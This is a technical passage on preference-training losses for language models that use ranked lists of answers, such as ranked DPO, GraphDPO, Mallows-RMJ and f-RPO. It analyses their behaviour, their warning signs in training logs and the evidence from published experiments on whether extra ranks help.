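where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ranked DPO loss. Finding the maximum by trial would mean checking 362,880 rankings of nine answers. Wu and colleagues prove that sorting is enough, because the worst ranking lists the answers from the lowest implicit reward to the highest.

They define the loss for full rankings, but the argument also applies to top-k rankings. The least probable ranking lists the k items with the lowest weights in ascending order, because this keeps the numerators small and the denominators large. In the worked example, the worst top-2 ranking is "D, B", with a loss of 3.085. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 2.436 + 0.05 × 3.085 = 2.469.

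When there are only two answers and the policy agrees with the judge, the robust loss is lowest when the winner leads by log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.94 for ρ = 0.05, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap. If the policy disagrees with the judge, the observed ranking is itself the worst case, so the robust loss equals the ordinary one. The method therefore limits how confident the policy becomes after learning a wrong label, but does not weaken the label's effect while the policy still disagrees with it.

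The developer has to tune ρ. Wu and colleagues also consider online training, in which the policy generates the candidate answers as it learns. The policy's parameters then affect both which answers appear and how the loss scores them, so the gradient needs an extra term.

### Ties and partial orders

Some feedback has no strict order to learn. If eight attempts at a mathematics problem include three correct ones, a program that checks the result has no reason to rank one correct attempt above another. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, propose GraphDPO for such cases. It treats the answers to a prompt as points in a graph and draws an arrow from each answer to every answer that is strictly worse. Tied answers have no arrow between them, and neither do answers that the feedback cannot compare, such as two programs that pass different tests but equally many. Each answer i with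 at least one arrow contributes

$$\ell_i = \log \Big( e^{\hat r_i} + \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} e^{\hat r_j} \Big) - \hat r_i$$

and the loss for the prompt is the average of these terms. For a top-k ranking, the ranked answers form a chain with all the unranked answers below it, and the terms are those of ranked DPO. The only change is the division by k, which gives a full ranking no more total weight than a single-best label. In the worked example, the loss is 2.436/2 = 1.218.

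Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, with ties, the loss no longer comes from a probability model of the whole ranking. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a judge ticks A and B as the best two. GraphDPO multiplies the probability that A beats C and D, 8/11, by the probability that B beats them, 4/7, which gives 0.416. The exact probability that A and B are the top two is 0.499. When a judge ticks two of three answers, the GraphDPO terms are exactly the invalid pairs described earlier, which bias the estimated gaps. The method therefore suits real ties, such as two correct solutions, better than ties that appear only because the interface did not record a preference.

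If a prompt has a verified solution, the developer can add it as an extra answer ranked above every worse one. The weight on its term starts between a quarter and a third of K and falls to 1 during training. The added solution helps mainly in the early stages, when the policy may produce no correct answer and the graph would otherwise have no arrows from a good answer to a bad one.

### Gaps, top ranks and noisy labels

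The losses differ most in how they treat a ranking that contradicts the policy. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the winner of a pair when the winner's implicit reward is 4 below the loser's, equal to it, or 4 above it. Because f-RPO needs individual rewards, the two answers are set at −2 and +2 or both at zero. Only comparisons within a row matter, because a developer can offset differences in overall scale by adjusting the learning rate.

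| Loss | Winner 4 behind | Level | Winner 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked DPO and GraphDPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.45 to 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Mallows-RMJ, −log φ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 7.39 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Ranked DPO makes its largest updates on pairs where the policy strongly contradicts the label, which is right if the labels are reliable. Reverse KL makes even larger updates on these pairs, so a single wrong label can dominate a training step. Ranked DPO also learns utility gaps from how often judges disagree, since its loss is lowest when the implicit rewards reproduce the observed frequencies. Mallows-RMJ and total variation make their largest updates on pairs the policy scores almost equally, and almost none on pairs where it strongly contradicts the label. This protects the policy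 from wrong labels, but it also makes learning very slow when the label is right and the policy is wrong.

Mallows-RMJ and f-RPO explicitly put extra weight on the top of the list. LiPO, another method for training on lists of answers, does this with LambdaLoss, a method borrowed from search engines. LambdaLoss weights each pair of answers by how much swapping them would change a ranking score that counts the top places most. Extra weight at the top suits a developer who mainly wants better first choices, and it limits the harm from carelessly assigned lower ranks.

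### Memory and time

Every method here needs the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for all K answers, and calculating the loss from them adds almost no time. GraphDPO's sums can be computed in time proportional to K when the answers fall into ordered groups, but the code for Liu and colleagues' experiments compares every pair because the extra time is negligible for nine answers or fewer.

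Tang and Feng report that training time hardly depends on k and grows roughly in proportion to K. Their runs took 1.5 hours with pairs and 3.5 hours with five answers, regardless of the choice model or whether they used one rank or two. When they split top-2 rankings of five answers into separate pairs, training took 11.5 hours, because each ranking implies seven pairs.

Memory is more likely to limit K, because a simple implementation stores the intermediate results for all K answers until it has computed the gradient. To avoid this, the developer can first compute the implicit rewards without storing the intermediate results, use the rewards to compute the pushes, and then process one answer at a time with its push as a fixed weight. This takes one more pass through the network per answer. The reference model's probabilities don't change for a fixed dataset, so the developer can compute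 them once and store them.

### When good answers become less likely

Ranked DPO raises B's implicit reward relative to those of C and D, but B can still become less likely. The same network parameters determine every answer's probability, so a step that lowers C's probability also lowers those of similar texts. In the extreme case, B and C are the same text, sampled twice. At the start of training, that text receives a push of +0.417 as B and −0.583 as C, so it becomes less likely. If C is instead a near-copy of B, and a push on C moves B nine tenths as much as an equal push on B itself, the net push on B is 0.417 − 0.9 × 0.583 = −0.108, which still makes B less likely.

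The loss does not prevent such a fall, because it depends only on the differences between implicit rewards. The next table shows log-ratios from two imaginary training runs with β = 0.1:

| | A | B | C | D | Ranked DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.49 |
| First run | +10 | +4 | −8 | −8 | 1.10 |
| Second run | −10 | −16 | −28 | −28 | 1.10 |

Both runs have the same loss, the same reward gaps and a perfect ranking. In the second, however, the policy is about nine million times less likely than the reference model to write B, and far less likely to write even A. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the candidate set, which no judge has seen. Those answers may be better or worse, and the only way to find out is to draw fresh samples from the policy.

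To notice this, a developer has to log the average log-ratio separately for each rank and for the unranked answers. Many training programs display the gap between preferred and rejected answers, which would look excellent in both runs. GraphDPO's code subtracts each prompt's average implicit reward before computing the loss. This does not change the loss, but the subtracted values always average zero, so the fall is hidden if the logs record those values.

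Some decline in the log-ratios is normal. If the reference model wrote the candidate answers, the expected log-ratio over all of them is minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it is never positive. A negative average over the whole set, such as the −0.5 in the first run, is therefore no cause for concern by itself. A steady fall in the log-ratios of the top-ranked answers is the warning sign.

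One remedy is to remove near-copies from the candidate set, and another is to add a small loss that directly rewards a high probability for the top-ranked answer. GraphDPO includes a separate penalty, computed on fresh samples, for moving away from the reference model, but this penalty fades to zero by the end of training. f-RPO resists the shift because it uses the level of each implicit reward. Its reverse KL loss would rise from 0.08 in the first run to 3.05 in the second, and its total variation loss from −0.14 to −0.07.

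### Other warning signs in the logs

Training can fail differently under each loss. Under ranked DPO, if reward gaps keep growing on the training data while the loss on held-out rankings rises, this suggests that the policy is memorising. Under Mallows-RMJ, some pairs may stay in the wrong order throughout training because their rewards are too far apart to produce much gradient. Under reverse KL, the loss can become negative and keep falling while the log-ratio of the last-ranked answer drops without limit.

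Ranking accuracy in the logs also depends on which score is used to compute it. An answer can have a higher implicit reward than another and still be less likely under the policy, if the reference model gave the other answer a much higher probability. Suppose B's implicit reward exceeds C's by 0.69, but C's log-probability under the reference model is 10 higher than B's. With β = 0.1, training has moved the log-probability difference by 6.9 in B's favour, so C is still about 22 times as likely as B. An accuracy based on implicit rewards would nevertheless count this pair as correct. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* gives the condition for the policy's probabilities to follow the ranking, which in this example requires β to be no more than 0.069.

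## Testing whether the extra ranks improved the model

A developer can tell from training logs that a policy has learned its rankings, but not whether it would have done as well with fewer ranks. Finding out requires training at least two policies, one with the extra ranks and one without, and comparing their outputs. Most published comparisons change several things at once, so the extra ranks may have contributed little to any improvement.

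### What a fair comparison holds equal

Five things can favour one side of a comparison:

- **Prompts.** A policy trained on more prompts, or easier ones, has an advantage whatever the label format.
- **Answers seen.** A ranking of five answers shows the policy more text than a pair does, even if the judge reports only the best.
- **Labelling cost.** With the reading times assumed earlier for long answers, 1,000 top-2 rankings of four take as long as 2,333 pairs.
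- **Training steps.** Splitting one ranking into many pairs can multiply the number of updates.
- **Tuning.** A new loss has an advantage if its developers search for good settings and give its rivals default ones.

No single comparison can hold all five equal. With the same prompts, a ranking of five shows the policy more answers than a pair does, and with the same number of answers, the pairs cover more prompts. Changing one thing at a time is more useful. To measure the effect of extra ranks, the developer changes k and keeps the candidate set and the loss the same. Comparing a random pair from each set with a single-best label on the whole set shows the effect of more answers. Training two policies on identical labels with different losses shows the effect of the loss.

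### From one rank to four

Tang and Feng ran the most detailed of these experiments. They took about 64,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection and had Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the answers, and they sorted the answers by score to get a full ranking. They then cut this ranking to the length each method needed, giving the pairwise methods the best and worst answers.

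The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge, here GPT-4.1-mini, compares the policy's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long. The last column gives the win rate against the preferred answers to the 1,961 prompts in the UltraFeedback test set. All figures are percentages, with standard errors in brackets.

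| Loss and feedback | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.40 (1.44) | 24.76 (0.42) | 42.51 (1.04) |
| Softmax, pair (DPO) | 40.24 (1.66) | 41.24 (0.35) | 62.36 (1.03) |
| Softmax, single-best | 48.08 (1.68) | 41.33 (0.29) | 64.64 (1.03) |
| Softmax, top-2 | 47.69 (1.67) | 40.12 (0.22) | 64.01 (1.04) |
| Mallows-RMJ, pair | 48.71 (1.67) | 39.33 (0.28) | 66.28 (1.02) |
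| Mallows-RMJ, single-best | 51.17 (1.67) | 39.19 (0.28) | 67.56 (1.01) |
| Mallows-RMJ, top-2 | 53.01 (1.68) | 41.95 (0.26) | 68.91 (1.00) |
| Mallows-RMJ, top-3 | 52.59 (1.69) | 41.05 (0.25) | – |
| Mallows-RMJ, top-4 | 51.08 (1.68) | 39.92 (0.26) | – |

The best ranked method beats DPO by 12.8 points on the ordinary win rate. Subtracting neighbouring rows shows where the gain comes from:

| What changed | Change in AlpacaEval win rate (standard error) |
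|---|---|
| Loss, softmax to Mallows-RMJ, same pair | +8.5 (2.4) |
| Answers, two to five, softmax | +7.8 (2.4) |
| Answers, two to five, Mallows-RMJ | +2.5 (2.4) |
| Second rank, softmax | −0.4 (2.4) |
| Second rank, Mallows-RMJ | +1.8 (2.4) |
| Third rank, Mallows-RMJ | −0.4 (2.4) |
| Fourth rank, Mallows-RMJ | −1.5 (2.4) |

Only the first two changes are clearly larger than their errors, and neither involves an extra rank. The effect of more answers also includes the effect of dropping the best-against-worst rule, which biases the estimated utility gaps under the softmax model.

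Under the softmax model, the second rank made no clear difference. Under Mallows-RMJ it raised all three win rates, but the gain on AlpacaEval is smaller than its standard error. The errors in the second table treat the two policies' results as independent, but both policies answered the same questions, so the true errors are probably smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the AlpacaEval error would be 1.7, and the gain would still be only about one standard error. With 805 questions, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five to seven points, depending on this correlation, and would usually miss a real gain of two points.

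Tang and Feng suggest that larger values of k add noise because the remaining answers are hard to tell apart. That is plausible for five answers from the same model, but the drops at the third and fourth ranks are also small enough to be due to chance. With only three answers per prompt, adding the second rank lowered the Mallows-RMJ win rate from 50.49 (1.68) to 49.65 (1.68), which is also within the error.

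### Length, other models and another judge

Most of the gains disappear when the win rates are controlled for answer length. Showing the policy five answers instead of two raised the softmax win rate by 7.8 points, but the length-controlled rate by only 0.1. With length control, the best Mallows-RMJ policy's lead over DPO fell from 12.8 points to 0.7. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from longer answers, which AI judges tend to favour.

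The second rank does better on this measure, raising the score by 2.8 points under Mallows-RMJ but lowering it by 1.2 under softmax. Both changes look large compared with the reported errors of 0.2 to 0.4. But those errors are much smaller than the 1.7-point error for ordinary win rates on the same questions, so they probably leave out part of the uncertainty. They also don't measure how much the result would vary if the policy were retrained with a different random seed.

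Tang and Feng also trained two other models, comparing Mallows-RMJ on top-2 rankings with pairwise methods:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, DPO | 56.13 (1.66) | 58.01 (0.18) |
| Gemma-2-9B, Mallows-RMJ top-2 | 59.82 (1.65) | 55.64 (0.11) |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 19.91 (1.34) | 23.32 (0.39) |
| Mistral-7B, Mallows-RMJ top-2 | 37.58 (1.68) | 29.57 (0.22) |

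The gain for Mistral is large on both measures, but the comparison changes the loss, the number of answers and the number of ranks at the same time.

On Arena-Hard, the order of the methods depended on which of two AI models judged the responses. The benchmark compares the policy's responses with those of an older version of GPT-4 on 500 technical prompts. The table gives win rates with 95% confidence intervals, which correspond to standard errors of about one point or less for most methods.

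| Loss and feedback | Judge GPT-4.1-mini | Judge GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, pair (DPO) | 32.6 (30.6 to 34.7) | 25.9 (24.7 to 27.3) |
| Softmax, single-best | 35.6 (33.6 to 37.4) | 25.1 (23.1 to 27.0) |
| Softmax, top-2 | 35.8 (33.2 to 38.2) | 24.9 (23.6 to 26.5) |
| Mallows-RMJ, pair | 36.5 (34.3 to 38.6) | 27.4 (25.8 to 28.9) |
| Mallows-RMJ, single-best | 36.3 (34.6 to 37.9) | 25.4 (23.8 to 27.3) |
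| Mallows-RMJ, top-2 | 37.2 (35.0 to 39.4) | 25.8 (24.1 to 27.5) |

With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the top-2 Mallows-RMJ policy came first and DPO last. With GPT-5-mini, the Mallows-RMJ policy trained on pairs came first and DPO second, and all six intervals overlap.

A claim about sample efficiency also depends on what the comparison holds equal. Mallows-RMJ with top-2 rankings reached results comparable to full-data DPO with much less data, and performed well after roughly 40% of the full data. But 40% of the prompts with five answers each contain as many answers as all the prompts with two. Training on them also takes about as long, 1.4 hours compared with 1.5. If people had to label the data, using fewer prompts could still save money, depending on how long each ranking took.

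### Why training on all pairs did so badly

Tang and Feng also split the top-2 rankings into all their implied pairs and trained ordinary DPO on those. The labels contain the same information as in the softmax top-2 run, but the results were much worse:

| | Softmax, top-2 | DPO on all implied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 47.69 (1.67) | 38.47 (1.65) |
| Length-controlled | 40.12 (0.22) | 33.02 (0.24) |
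| UltraFeedback win rate | 64.01 (1.04) | 51.95 (1.08) |
| Training time | 3.5 hours | 11.5 hours |

Statistical theory does not predict a gap this large. For a full ranking of five equally good answers, pair-splitting loses only about 8% of the precision. A more likely cause is the amount of training. Each ranking becomes seven pairs, so with the same batch size, the policy receives seven times as many updates as it would from one pair per prompt. The two ranked answers each appear in four of those pairs, which could cause the kind of overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues found when they shuffled the pairs from their rankings.

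A fairer test would keep all seven pairs in one update and tune the learning rate separately for each loss. Until someone runs it, the result is good evidence against shuffling all the pairs into an ordinary DPO dataset, but weak evidence against the pair-splitting loss itself.

### Ranked and pairwise DPO at equal steps

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, the f-RPO paper, compares the losses after the same number of training steps. The researchers took 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts and collected one answer to each from five generators, ranging from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. A Skywork reward model again ranked the answers. The researchers kept only prompts where all adjacent answers in the ranking differed by at least 0.5 in reward, which left 2,279. Of these, 1,675 were for training and 369 for testing.

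They tested whether the trained policy's probabilities put the five answers to a test prompt in the right order. They scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, so that longer answers didn't score lower just because they contain more tokens. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the policy's ranking and the reward model's, which is 1 for the same order, 0 on average for a random order and −1 for the reverse. The standard errors are across five training runs.

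| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 (0.001) | 0.042 (0.004) | 0.448 (0.001) |
| Ranked DPO | 0.113 (0.002) | 0.047 (0.005) | 0.453 (0.001) |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 (0.002) | 0.129 (0.004) | 0.486 (0.001) |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 (0.004) | 0.154 (0.007) | 0.483 (0.001) |

Ranked DPO did slightly better than pairwise DPO at all three sizes, though the difference for the 1.5B model is within the error. Switching to f-RPO made a much larger difference.

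This comparison measures the effect of the loss function more than that of the extra ranks. Each pairwise update used 160 pairs, and each ranked update used 16 rankings. A ranking of five implies ten pairs, so both methods probably learned from the same comparisons. With the same number of updates, splitting the rankings into pairs made the model only slightly worse, which supports the explanation that too many updates caused the poor all-pairs result above.

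The standard errors don't include the variation that comes from the choice of test prompts. For a random order of five answers, the Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average over 369 prompts has a standard error of about 0.026. Much of this error may cancel when two policies are tested on the same prompts, but a difference of 0.005 could still depend on which prompts the researchers held out.

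All the methods used the same learning rate and the same β. With 1,675 training prompts and 16 rankings per update, a run lasts only about 105 updates. Some of f-RPO's lead could therefore come from faster learning under these settings rather than a better final policy.

The researchers also measured how often a trained policy's answers beat those of its own untrained base model on the AlpacaEval questions:

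| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked DPO | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows-RMJ | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

The paper gives no standard errors for these rates, but with 805 questions, sampling alone would produce standard errors of up to 1.8 points. On Llama 8B, the first three methods are therefore indistinguishable from no training. The test did not include pairwise DPO, so the win rates show how the ranked losses differ from each other but not whether training on rankings works better than training on pairs.

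### Why depth helped in one study and not in the other

The f-RPO paper reports that deeper rankings improved a 1.5B Qwen model on both Spearman correlation and the share of prompts where the policy gave the best answer the highest score. Tang and Feng found no steady gain beyond two ranks, but depth means something different in each study. In the f-RPO paper, it is the number of answers in a fully ranked list, so each increase adds both an answer and a rank. Tang and Feng kept five answers and changed only how many ranks the loss used. When they instead increased the number of answers, using Mallows-RMJ with single-best labels, their results also rose, from 48.71 (1.67) with pairs to 50.49 (1.68) with three answers and 51.17 (1.67) with five.

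Spearman correlation and win rate also measure different things. Spearman correlation rises when a model orders the fourth and fifth answers correctly, which is what the lower ranks train it to do. Win rate depends on the answers the policy writes, and a policy can get better at ordering weak answers without writing better ones. After total-variation training, for example, the 7B Qwen model's Spearman correlation rose from 0.439 to 0.486, but the share of prompts on which it scored the best answer highest fell from 29.3% to 28.4% (0.1).

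The lower ranks were easier to learn in the f-RPO study because filtering by reward gap removed near-ties and the generators differed widely in ability. Before filtering, the weakest generator's answer came last on 80% of prompts. Tang and Feng drew all five answers from one model, so their fourth and fifth places often depended on much smaller differences.

The starting models may matter too. The f-RPO experiments used base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions and can learn basic habits from a clearly bad answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had those habits, and it learned from its own answers.

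### Captions, robots and deliberately wrong rankings

In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) had an AI model add errors to a detailed video caption one at a time. Each caption in the resulting chain contains all the errors of the one before it plus a new one, so the correct ranking is known. The researchers trained two small video models for 1,000 steps on these chains in three ways. DPO used only the top two captions, a winner-only method compared the best caption with all the others, and ranked DPO used the full order.

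An AI judge scored the models' captions from 1 to 10 on four qualities, using videos from two datasets. Here are the scores for relevance on one of them, PE-Video:

| Training | PerceptionLM-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, top two captions | 7.57 | 7.33 |
| Best caption against the rest | 7.57 | 7.35 |
| Full ranking | 7.67 | 7.46 |

The full ranking beat the winner-only method on 15 of the 16 scores and tied on the other, but the average gain was only 0.08 points, and the table has no standard errors. Using more captions without their order barely improved the scores, the opposite of the softmax result on AlpacaEval. In a comparison of captions for 100 videos, people preferred the full-ranking model's captions to the winner-only model's 53% of the time. The standard error was five points, so this result is compatible with no preference.

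The robot-learning study *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tested replacing pairs of images with ranked lists. In each training round, the vision-language model answered four queries, each with two images or a longer list. A policy trained on pairs succeeded in 89% of attempts at opening a drawer, 39% at closing a door and 38% at pressing a button, with standard errors of 5, 21 and 16 points. Training on rankings with the joint likelihood gave 80%, 47% and 30%, averaged over lists of three, four and five images. The paper emphasises that at least one list length was competitive on every task, but choosing the best of three lengths after seeing the results biases the comparison in favour of rankings.

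The researchers also tried a single ranking of three images per round on the drawer task. This took 182 queries, compared with 728 for pairs. The success rate was 49% (17) with rankings, ranging from 0% to 85% across runs, and 89% (5) with pairs. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.093), but five runs are too few to conclude that one ranking can replace four pairs.

Wu and colleagues tested what happens when rankings contain mistakes. They trained on UltraFeedback rankings of four answers and deliberately corrupted some of them. One kind of corruption swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower-ranked answer to first place. They then measured agreement with correct rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The results below are for Qwen3-8B:

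| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Ranked DPO | Robust ranked DPO, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong answer first in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Close swaps did little harm, and ranked DPO trained entirely on rankings with such swaps still scored slightly higher than DPO trained on correct labels. A wrong first place did much more harm, although the remaining ranks preserved some useful information. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, ranked DPO had no advantage on correct labels, scoring 0.288 compared with 0.298 for DPO. Wu and colleagues report no standard errors for these results, so small differences may be due to chance.

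They also trained policies on answers the policies had just generated, ranked by a reward model. Using four candidates instead of two did not help ranked DPO. For the 8B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's preferred one 25.0% of the time with two candidates and 23.8% with four. For the 0.6B model, the rates were 7.8% and 5.9%. With ρ = 0.05, four candidates did slightly better than two for both models, with rates of 28.9% against 27.7% for the 8B model and 9.4% against 7.1% for the 0.6B model.

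### Sorted scores are not human rankings

None of these five studies trained its policies on rankings made by people. In the caption study, the order came from the added errors, and in the robot-learning study, a vision-language model ranked the images together. Tang and Feng and the f-RPO researchers sorted answers by reward-model score, as did Wu and colleagues when their policies generated new answers. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order never contradicts itself, the same answers always get the same ranking, and the fourth-place answer is scored the same way as the first. People can change their minds, and in at least some surveys they become less reliable at lower ranks.

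Once the reward model has scored five answers, sorting them also gives a full ranking with no more labelling work than a single-best label. Even the pairwise arm in Tang and Feng's experiment needed all five scores to find the worst answer. Such experiments can show whether a training method is able to use a longer ranking, but not whether the ranking is worth the time a person would need to produce it.

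A reward model still makes mistakes, but they differ from a tired annotator's. A model that favours long answers does so at every rank and on every prompt, so training on extra ranks reinforces that bias. Wu and colleagues' experiment swapped answers at random, which reproduces neither this consistent bias nor the mixture of fatigue, guesswork and differing tastes in human rankings.

### A test with human rankings

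A developer could measure the value of the second rank with the following plan. The times again assume one minute to read a long answer and 15 seconds for each comparison, so the developer should replace them with times measured in a pilot.

1. **Collect the rankings.** Sample four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, remove near-copies and shuffle the order. Ask annotators for their first choice, then the second, then the third, and record the time after each. This would take about 458 hours. Have the same annotators rank 500 of the sets again after a few weeks, to measure how reliable each rank is.
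2. **Vary only the ranks.** Train policies on the first choice, the top two and the full ranking, using the same loss, prompts, answers and number of updates. The comparison between one rank and two is the main test, and the developer should fix it before seeing any results.
3. **Measure the other two gains separately.** For the effect of more answers, train on one random pair from each set and compare with the single-best policy. For the effect of the loss, train on the full rankings with a second loss, and with all pairs from each ranking in one update.
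4. **Repeat at equal cost.** In the time needed for 5,000 single-best labels, annotators could produce 4,524 top-2 rankings or 4,318 full rankings. Cut the datasets to these sizes and train again. For pairs, collect 10,556 fresh comparisons on new prompts, which would take about 396 hours.
5. **Tune equally.** Give every method the same number of trials, for instance six combinations of learning rate and β, and choose the best on separate validation prompts. Then train ten policies per method with different random seeds.
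6. **Compare the policies directly.** Match each top-2 policy with a single-best policy and compare them on 300 new prompts, using different prompts for each of the ten matches. If the true win rate varies between matches with a standard deviation of one point, these 3,000 comparisons have about an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 53%. If the standard deviation is two points, the detectable rate is about 53.5%.
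7. **Check the judge.** Use two AI judges, show the answers in random order and report length-controlled results as well. Have people judge 800 of the comparisons, which takes about 30 hours and is enough to detect a win rate of 55%, apart from variation between training runs.

If the top-2 policies win when the number of prompts is equal but not when annotation time is equal, the second rank contains useful information, but the developer would do better to spend the time on more prompts.
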